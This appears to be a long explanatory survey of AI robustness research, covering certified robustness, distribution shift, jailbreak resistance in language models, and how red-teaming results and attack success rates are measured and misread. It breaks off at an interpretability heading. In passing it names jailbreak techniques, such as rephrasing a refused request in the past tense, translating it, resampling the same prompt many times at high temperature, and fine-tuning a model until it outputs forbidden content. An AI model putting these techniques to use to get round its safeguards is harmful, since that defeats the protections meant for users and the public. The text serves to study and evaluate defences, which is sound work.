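Suppose the noise level is 0.5, the top answer gets at least 90% of the vote, and the runner-up gets at most 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. The proof is based on the most fragile classifier that could have produced these votes. For that classifier, a change of size 0.32 lowers the top answer's share from 90% to about 74%, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, tying it with the runner-up.

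The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value in the picture. Each value runs from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, a range that an ordinary image file divides into 255 steps. A radius of 0.64 lets an adversary change one colour value by about 163 steps, a hundred values by about 16 each, or a thousand by about 5 each.

Many harmless changes fall outside this radius. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by a single step, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5, more than twice the certified radius. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel, or adding fog or a sticker, usually changes it by much more. The classifier may well still label all of these pictures correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also proved that the votes alone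 can't justify a larger radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this kind of noise can only certify a region with the same radius in every direction, so researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify other shapes.

In the same example, a typical copy of the picture with random noise at level 0.5 lies about 194 away from the original, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The classifier gives the same answer on at least 90% of these noisy copies, but the proof only guarantees that deliberate changes within that radius won't change the answer.

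The guarantee has other limits that the phrase "certifiably robust" doesn't convey. It applies to the voting procedure, and the underlying classifier may still be fragile. It is also statistical, because the votes are estimated from a finite number of copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 copies per picture, with at most a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. The procedure also declines to answer when the vote is close, and an adversary can sometimes force a close vote with a change just inside the radius, which leaves the user without a prediction even though the winning class hasn't changed.

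A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. The researchers therefore reported *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to a given radius. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49%, and the same classifier got 67% of unaltered pictures right. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%, because the wider radius required more noise.

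### Surviving known attacks

Most robustness results come with no proof. Researchers run an attack that searches for input changes that cause errors, then report how accurate the model remains. A common defence, *adversarial training*, adds these altered inputs to the training data. If an attack fails on a picture, a better search might still succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many published defences.

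*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that attacks give an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy to 55%, and a certificate guarantees correct answers on 30% of the test pictures, even under attack. The true worst-case accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. A report of "55% robust accuracy" gives the highest value still possible, but the word "robust" makes it sound like a minimum.

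The software for these tests also tends to favour one sense of "robustness". *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 such tools and found that most concentrate on attacks that alter the input to a finished model. Support for language models was more limited. In January 2026, only five of the 28 tools had changed their main code in the previous 180 days. An inactive tool may still work, but it won't include attacks published after its developers stopped updating it.

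### From altered pictures to new ones

Until about 2020, many researchers hoped that a model hardened against artificial changes to images would also cope better with natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included blur, simulated fog and adversarial changes to pixels. The natural ones used unmodified pictures from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original test set with new photographs.

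They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new pictures, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly better on the new pictures, but it loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore asked whether a model does better on new pictures than its standard accuracy would predict. They defined *effective robustness* as

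$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new pictures, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on new pictures that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve. A model that merely follows the general trend scores zero.

Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to ImageNetV2. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to blur, fog and similar corruptions. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial changes was −0.05, practically zero. Training on much more data sometimes helped a little. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but another model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data did slightly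 worse than the trend.

There were exceptions. When the new pictures were neighbouring frames of a video, adversarially trained models beat the trend by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one collection and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the test used each model's worst frame, much as an adversary would. But adversarial training had also lowered these models' general accuracy so much that, in a comparison using one common design, they were 8.5 points less accurate on the first collection's difficult frames than models without it. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model beat the trend by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7.

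So transfer does occur, but a developer can't assume it will. The correlations describe image models from 2020 and the few natural shifts for which test sets existed. Taori and colleagues also warned against using their results to argue against studying adversarial changes, which are a real security problem whether or not robustness to them predicts robustness to other changes.

### Forbidden output and the missing radius

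Counting edits is a poor measure of how different two texts are, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while translating it changes nearly every letter and preserves the meaning. Schwinn and colleagues make the same point about the distances used for images. There is no agreed safe radius for text in general, but researchers can still set one for a narrow task. For example, one group cited in *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe radius for text classifiers in terms of word substitutions.

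A further difficulty is that jailbreaks have no original input from which to measure a distance, as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Instructions for a weapon, for example, are forbidden whatever the prompt was. In image classification, the right answer depends on the picture, so researchers limited the size of the change to keep the right answer the same. Without that limit, an adversary could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to answer "dog". Even with the limit, researchers regarded passing such a test as necessary for robustness, not sufficient.

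*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) calls the older requirement *label invariance* and the newer one *output safety*. Label invariance requires a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, while output safety requires it to avoid harmful content regardless of the prompt. Hu and colleagues train with a worst-case formula that looks like the one for images, and they apply the changes to the numbers by which the model represents words, where distance can be measured. But they set the permitted radius to infinity and limit the attack only by the number of search steps, so the formula no longer bounds the size of the change.

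Without such a bound, researchers have to decide which attacks should count. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text the user has supplied. A strict reading of output safety would count this as a successful attack, although the user learns nothing from it. An adversary with a copy of the parameters can also fine-tune the model until it outputs the forbidden information, even if this ruins its other abilities. Fine-tuning would be pointless as a test of an image classifier, since anyone can fine-tune one to give wrong answers.

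Schwinn and colleagues note that a useful check on robustness tests for image classifiers doesn't carry over to language models. An image classifier must fail if the adversary may replace the whole picture, so if a defence appears to survive such an attack, the test is broken. As of 2025, even attacks with no limit on the prompt often failed against language models unless people put considerable effort into them, so a failed attack could mean that the model was safe or that the attack was weak.

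### Transfer between kinds of robustness in language models

Adversarially trained language models can refuse a request that contains a long, optimised attack string, then comply when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst-case changes to a fixed set of prompts, but those prompts cover too little of the language people use. The worst-case loss can therefore be low around the training prompts and high elsewhere, as with the road signs in snow.

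Their remedy starts from harmful answers and uses a second language model to generate prompts that would naturally lead to them. They produced 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and ran adversarial training on those. They report substantially better resistance than with earlier methods. This result supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that the new prompts cover everything a user might type.

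Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They tried two methods on both adversarial changes and unfamiliar data. The first, meant to protect against adversarial changes, has the model inspect and clean up suspicious input before answering. The second, meant to help with unfamiliar data, rewrites unfamiliar text to resemble familiar examples.

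In one test, models judged whether a text was positive or negative after someone had tampered with the wording of the task. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, got 77.4% right with neither method applied. The method meant to protect against tampering lowered this to 58.3%, while rewriting, the method meant for unfamiliar data, raised it to 80.9%. Mixtral, another model of that period, showed the opposite pattern, with the protective method raising accuracy from 80.2% to 85.5% and rewriting lowering it to 69.2%. Across all the tests, the two kinds of robustness were positively correlated in Mixtral, negatively correlated in Llama 2 13B, and showed no clear correlation in the smaller Llama 2 7B.

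This was a small study. Each model ran under only three conditions, one of the two sets of unfamiliar data had just 100 examples, and the researchers assumed, without checking, that the models had never seen data like it. The results are enough to refute a general rule that a model with one kind of robustness will also have the other, but too few to support any rule about which models behave in which way.

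More recent work also gives little support for measuring robustness on a single scale. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that adapting a model to a new task often made it more vulnerable to attack even when its ordinary performance improved, though larger models were less affected. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the ranking of disturbances depended on the metric and was only partly consistent across models. The data also didn't support a uniform ranking of model families by robustness.

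These experiments all show that evidence for one kind of robustness can mislead people about another. They don't measure how many papers or products contain that mistake, or whether it has caused harm.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues, writing about the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, propose two questions for completing a robustness claim. The questions are "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance should stay stable, and "robustness to what", meaning which changes the system should withstand.

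Two studies tested the robustness of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, the developers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six adversarial attacks, at three strengths each. In the other, the developers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change in images. The studies thus measured the robustness of nearly the same thing, but to changes that have almost nothing in common. A hospital would learn little about tampering from the tuberculosis study, or about a different patient population from the kidney study.

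Which property is robust can matter just as much. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, where letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose the filter is 95% accurate on both sharp and blurry videos, but it mostly errs by blocking harmless videos when they are sharp and by letting harmful ones through when they are blurry. Its accuracy is robust to blur, even though it protects children less well when videos are blurry.

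The two questions don't cover every detail, such as how large the changes may be. Tamponi and colleagues build on a philosophical analysis by Freiesleben and Grote, which treats robustness as a relation between a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (the range of changes) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). In the smoothing example, the target is the answer to one picture, the modifier is the picture's colour values, the domain is every change smaller than 0.64, and the tolerance is zero.

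A robustness claim can specify its target, modifier, domain and tolerance and still omit the evidence. Two developers may both state that a classifier keeps its answer under every change smaller than 0.64, one because of a proof and the other because an attack found no counterexample. Only the proof rules out the possibility that a better attack would find one.

These uses of "robustness" do have a common core. Tamponi and colleagues say that every definition they reviewed comes down to stability of performance. This shared meaning is useful because it allows researchers to ask the same questions about a tissue scanner and a chatbot. It also helps explain how adversarial training could move from image classifiers to language models.

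Users want more than stability, however. A classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly stable. Tamponi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the system already performs well under normal conditions. That assumption suits the tissue scanner but fits jailbreak resistance less well. A language model that answers every harmful request, however the user words it, is also perfectly stable, but no developer would call it robust. Schwinn and colleagues describe a milder case: robustness benchmarks penalise models for reproducing copyrighted text, which some models do without any attack because their developers never trained them not to. A poor score then reflects a choice about what the model should do rather than instability under attack.

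Even where "robustness" does mean stability of performance, that definition doesn't determine what evidence is needed. Taori and colleagues measured how stable the same kind of accuracy was, for the same models, under adversarial changes and on newly collected photographs. Both results measure stability of performance, but the correlation between them was −0.05.

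## What can a red-teaming exercise show?

When a developer says that its language model resists jailbreaks, the evidence often comes from *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. The published result may be one alarming transcript, the percentage of attacks that succeeded, or a single sentence in a launch announcement. People have used such results to conclude that a particular failure exists, to estimate how often failures occur, and to argue that a system is safe enough to release.

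One transcript can prove that a failure exists. To estimate how often failures occur, testers need a sensible way to choose their attempts and count the successful ones. The case for release also depends on things that testers can't learn from attacks alone, such as how much harm a failure would do and how much risk is acceptable.

### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled Soviet behaviour. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Soviet Union, but the Prussian pieces were red more than a century earlier.

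Military red teams also came to argue against their own side's plans. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a September 2003 report to the Pentagon, counts people who play devil's advocate as red teams, along with those who play the enemy. A devil's advocate exercise succeeds if it exposes a bad assumption, and nobody expects it to produce a failure rate.

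In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent teams to act as attackers against classified computer systems. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the modern version, in which people with hacking skills try to gain access to a specific physical or digital target. It is usually clear whether an attack succeeded, because the team either gets in or doesn't. Even so, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older warning from this field that red teaming "is not an audit".

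Some researchers were red teaming language models before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but the term became widely known in AI only afterwards. Red teaming now often means getting a model to produce hateful, pornographic, biased or false text, which ordinary users can also do by accident. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers tried it at the hacking conference DEF CON, where the organisers welcomed novices and even children. Success is harder to recognise in such an exercise than in a break-in. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes one public event where judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand.

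Specialists disagree about which older practice AI red teaming should follow. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat it as a branch of computer security, in which a red team simulates attacks to help defenders protect a system in real use. Microsoft's testers take a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They aim to imitate real attacks on whole products instead of testing the model alone. Majumdar and his co-authors want red teams to return to the role of devil's advocate. Their red team would start before anyone had built anything and would ask, among other things, whether the problem needs AI at all.

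Research practice is broader than any of these proposals. Feffer and colleagues collected 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks and sorted them by approach.

| Approach | What the testers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | People write the prompts and assess the outputs | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | AI models help to write test cases or find errors | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | A program keeps modifying a prompt until something goes wrong | 14 |
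| Targeted attack | Testers exploit a particular weak point, such as poor support for some languages | 28 |

The survey also sorted the papers by type of risk. Of these, 69 dealt with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt with outputs that the survey considers unacceptable in any setting, such as leaked private information, while 14 covered both types and 2 covered neither. The search terms included "jailbreak", so some of the papers may not call their own work red teaming. The survey still shows how many different activities specialists group under the term.

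### Showing that a failure exists

A single verified example refutes the claim that a system never does something. Feffer and colleagues describe how researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and published it 90 days later. After publication, OpenAI changed the system to make the attack less likely to work. People could see that there was something to fix without knowing how often the attack succeeded.

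Much red teaming aims only to show that a failure exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) criticises the statistics that red teamers publish, but exempts exercises meant as an "existence proof". Such exercises can find problems that nobody had thought to test for, and it would be unreasonable to fault them for not producing a failure rate. Feffer and colleagues examined six company and public exercises, and all six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

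Testers commonly ask models how to build a bomb because developers say their models shouldn't answer that question. An answer therefore proves that a safeguard failed, which is worth knowing. But it may not give anyone a dangerous ability they lacked before, since, as Feffer and colleagues note, related information is available in encyclopedias and popular fiction.

The defence of exploratory red teaming fails when somebody reports the examples as a percentage. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The share of their attempts that succeeded would probably overstate how often ordinary users meet a failure, and it would not measure the kinds of harm they skipped.

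This mixture of searching and counting seems to be common among people who build red-teaming datasets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of them for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Twenty described red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and the other two as detecting unacceptable content. When evaluating their work, the twenty emphasised the attack success rate, how much of the space they had covered and how varied their prompts were.

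### What an attack success rate estimates

The standard statistic in red-teaming research is the *attack success rate*, the share of test goals for which a judge decides that an attempt to elicit unwanted output succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy to ask when it makes sense to compare two of these rates. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive and 40% on the old one do, the new drug looks better, unless the researchers counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one. A larger sample would make both percentages more precise without making them comparable.

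Working out what an attack success rate measures starts with the threat model. One version has three parts: success criteria that define exactly what counts as unwanted output, a population of harmful requests that the test prompts should fairly sample, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do.

The threat model makes it possible to define the *estimand*, the underlying quantity that the measured rate is meant to estimate. If the attacker makes one try per request, the estimand is

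$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P); P) = 1\right].$$

Here $P$ is a harmful request from the population $\mathcal{D}$, and $L(P)$ is the model's response. The function $s$ equals 1 if the response really meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. So $\alpha_1$ is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request works on a single try.

Testers can't observe $s$ directly, so they use a *judge*, which may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help", or another language model. The judge can be wrong, and then the measured rate differs from the estimand even with very many prompts.

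The last step is *aggregation*, the rule for combining several tries at the same goal. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of $K$ tries works, which changes the estimand to

$$\alpha_K = \Pr\left[\,s(R_k; P) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le K\,\right],$$

where $P$ is again drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R_k$ is the model's response on try number $k$. Despite its name, then, an attack success rate usually isn't the share of attacks that succeed. It is the share of *goals* that the attacker reaches, and more tries can only raise it.

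Two rates are worth comparing if they estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately. The choice of prompts can make a rate inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would lead to a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and described it as surprising given the policy. A model could reach such a rate largely by answering questions it was allowed to answer.

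### One try against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak with a well-known older one on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their jailbreak and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The newer method varied the settings that control how the model selects words. It collected eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per prompt, and a program picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. The older method adjusted the attack on each prompt over 500 steps, after which the judge assessed a single response. The figure of 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

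The number of tries matters enormously. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Even a prompt that works once in a thousand tries has about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would judge 392 of the 500 intermediate versions that the older method produced.

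They also repeated part of the experiment to see whether the settings made the model more vulnerable, including *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. On a single try, about 20% of the prompts worked under nearly all the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But when they drew 49 responses to each prompt with the same settings and counted the prompt as successful if any response was, the success rate rose with temperature.

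A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 out of 100 prompts always work and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether the attacker tries each prompt once or 49 times. Then suppose that at a higher temperature, every prompt works 20% of the time. The success rate for a single try is still 20%, but over 49 tries almost every prompt will work at least once. In the real experiment, the higher temperature also lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it slightly above zero for others.

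Sending the same prompt repeatedly is a strong attack, and a new jailbreak has to beat it to count as an advance. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested on this model scored 0.88 ± 0.04, and many of the others scored below 0.6.

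The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses but didn't check this. Both numbers also depend on the same doubtful prompts. The result is a good reason to require repeated asking as a baseline, but it doesn't prove that the best jailbreak was no better than repeated asking.

In comparing 0.89 with 0.31, researchers clearly used evidence about one quantity to support a claim about another. Chouldechova and colleagues chose this example to make their point. They also found that the papers they read often define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the published code, so it is hard to count how many other comparisons have the same flaw.

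### When the judge is wrong

Two rates can have the same estimand and still differ because of the judge. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

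Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true harmful-response rate of 0.5, and a judge correctly judges 80% of each model's responses. With 1,000 responses per model, 500 of them harmful, the example works out as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge recognises | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags by mistake | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
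| Responses counted as successful attacks | 460 | 600 |
| Measured attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model B looks considerably less safe, although the two models are equally vulnerable. The judge is 80% accurate on both models but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so reporting its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

There is evidence that real judges do this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attack instead, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing their order.

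Wan and colleagues tested the effect by giving eight automatic judges the same set of responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand. By her labels, the attack succeeded in 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's, no clear difference. A classifier from the benchmark HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 2 look more vulnerable, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look more vulnerable.

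The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses hand-labelled as successful attacks, and 14 of the 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool assessed only the response, not the request. It flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons, so a model could score worse for explaining what it was refusing to do.

The disagreement between judges was limited. Under six of the eight judges, the two models' rates were within one percentage point of each other, and only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Every judge also gave a far higher rate for a second attack, which alters the model itself and succeeds most of the time, than for the first. A large difference between attacks can apparently persist when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues tested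 only two older models, with English prompts from one dataset, and they treat the hand labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

Judges disagree partly because their success criteria differ. One may count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while another counts only text that could plausibly cause harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding underwear, two of the judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge. When a paper gives no definition, readers can't check whether the judge applied the right one, though the paper's conclusion may still be correct.

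Even a small error rate in the judge can seriously inflate the measured attack success rate when one success in many tries is enough to count. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time. A model that never produced anything harmful would still appear to fail on about 64% of prompts after 50 tries each, because $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$. In practice, a judge's mistakes on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller. But any rate based on the best of many tries, including the 0.83 from repeated asking, is reliable only if the judge raises very few false alarms.

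### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit after $n$ attempts without a success is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

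This limit assumes that the judge recognises every success. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes that Wan and colleagues had labelled by hand. With a judge that misses that share, the upper limit on the true success rate after 300 tries with no recorded success is about 1.8% instead of 1%.

The tries also have to be independent. Some practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that many test prompts differ by only a few words. Three hundred near-copies of one request may provide little more information than the first few.

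A failure rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million requests from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker can also repeat a request. If every harmful prompt works 1% of the time, trying one 392 times will almost always produce at least one success. But if one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt gains the attacker nothing. A test that tries 300 different prompts once each can't distinguish these cases.

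Above all, the limit on the average success rate applies only to attempts drawn from the same distribution as the test. An adversary who adapts learns from each refusal, borrows tricks that have worked for others, and concentrates on whatever seems weak. The limit therefore doesn't apply to their chance of success, just as a classifier's low average loss on ordinary photographs doesn't limit its worst-case loss.

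The result also doesn't extend to conditions that the testers left out. In the interview study, 19 of the 22 practitioners had worked only with single prompts, not longer conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which this matters. When asked to help produce a large number of social media posts for a political campaign, Llama 3 asked for more details. In a test that ends after one reply, this isn't a violation, though the model might well have written the posts if the conversation had continued.

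### From test results to a release

The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined illustrate red-teaming practice up to early 2024. Five were company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON. All six revealed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release.

The companies proposed or adopted measures to reduce the harmful behaviour, and these may have been enough to make the released systems safe. But the details of the fixes were often missing, so outsiders could rarely tell whether a problem had gone away. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports, so they may have missed companies that shelved a model without publishing a report.

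The exercises also differed greatly in effort. Paid crowdworkers and conference visitors spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported six to seven months of red teaming before release. A launch announcement could describe either as red-team testing. Feffer and colleagues conclude that companies and regulators who treat red teaming as an answer to every risk come close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They note that they could judge only what companies had disclosed.

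An internal red team may also be reluctant to recommend against release because its members work for the company that wants to launch the product. An external team may be more willing, but it usually has no power to stop the launch.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) shows how this pressure can affect the tests themselves. It draws on interviews with 17 people who did red teaming or closely related work in China, mostly at technology companies and universities. Eleven said red teaming starts after developers have built the software, and four said it happened just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay.

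One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another tester's team, working on weather-prediction software, found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI system. Managers ordered the team to stop its attacks. A red team that holds back will report fewer failures, and someone who reads only the final count can't tell whether the team held back or the system improved.

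Some organisations tested little beyond what regulators would check. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender. Another expert described receiving a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and writing prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. Passing this test shows that the chatbot avoided those terms in response to those prompts, but it could still give dangerous advice in ordinary words.

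These accounts come from a small group of people whom the researchers found through social networks and referrals, so they can't show how common such pressure is. The researchers also didn't follow any of the products after release to see whether users were harmed. But the study describes specific cases in which the result of an exercise depended on what managers wanted as well as on how the system behaved.

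Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning a red-teaming exercise. Before it begins, the organisers should state which system they are testing, which threat model they are using and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards they should report what the exercise cost, what they will do about the problems it found, and who is responsible for the fixes. If a company wants to cite red teaming as a reason for release, the acceptable level of risk is the most useful of these, because stating it commits the company in advance to what result would count against release.

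## What does calling a model "interpretable" promise?

Red teaming can only find failures that somebody manages to provoke, so many safety researchers also want to look inside the model. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms that would produce it. On this view, interpretability research would let people predict what a model will do in untested situations, but a lot of the work called interpretability promises much less.

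In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Researchers wanted interpretable models so they could trust them, discover causes in the world, judge whether a model would work under new conditions, inform human decisions, or check for unfairness and meet legal demands for explanations.

These aims can conflict. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" therefore describes the model correctly, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to learn about pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might withhold the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

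### Four meanings in current use

Suppose a bank says its loan model is interpretable. The model may be a short points table that a loan officer can work through by hand. It may be a neural network with a second program that highlights the parts of each application that supposedly mattered. Researchers may have found that they can read the applicant's age from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Or they may have found that one group of units computes the ratio of debt to income and another compares that ratio with a limit, and confirmed this by changing those units.

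| Use | What it guarantees | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | A person can work out the output from the input and the parameters in reasonable time | People who try can't finish, or get a different output |
| Explanation added afterwards | The explanation identifies what the output depended on | The explanation stays the same when the model's learned parameters are gone |
| Readable information | Somebody can recover a stated property from the activations | The recovery method does just as well on arbitrary labels |
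| Causal account | Named parts of the network carry out named steps | Changing a part doesn't change the output as the account predicts |

Lipton calls the first of these *simulatability*, and points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs can fail the test while a small neural network passes it. A weaker property, *decomposability*, requires only that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning.

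Explanations added afterwards sometimes guarantee less than the table suggests. Lipton mentions a second model that put a game-playing system's strategy into words. Developers had trained this second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output could be plausible without describing what the system did.

The difference between readable information and a causal account matters a lot in the bank's case. Researchers may be able to read age from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. A regulator who suspects age discrimination needs to know whether changing that information changes the decision.

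### How "mechanistic interpretability" widened

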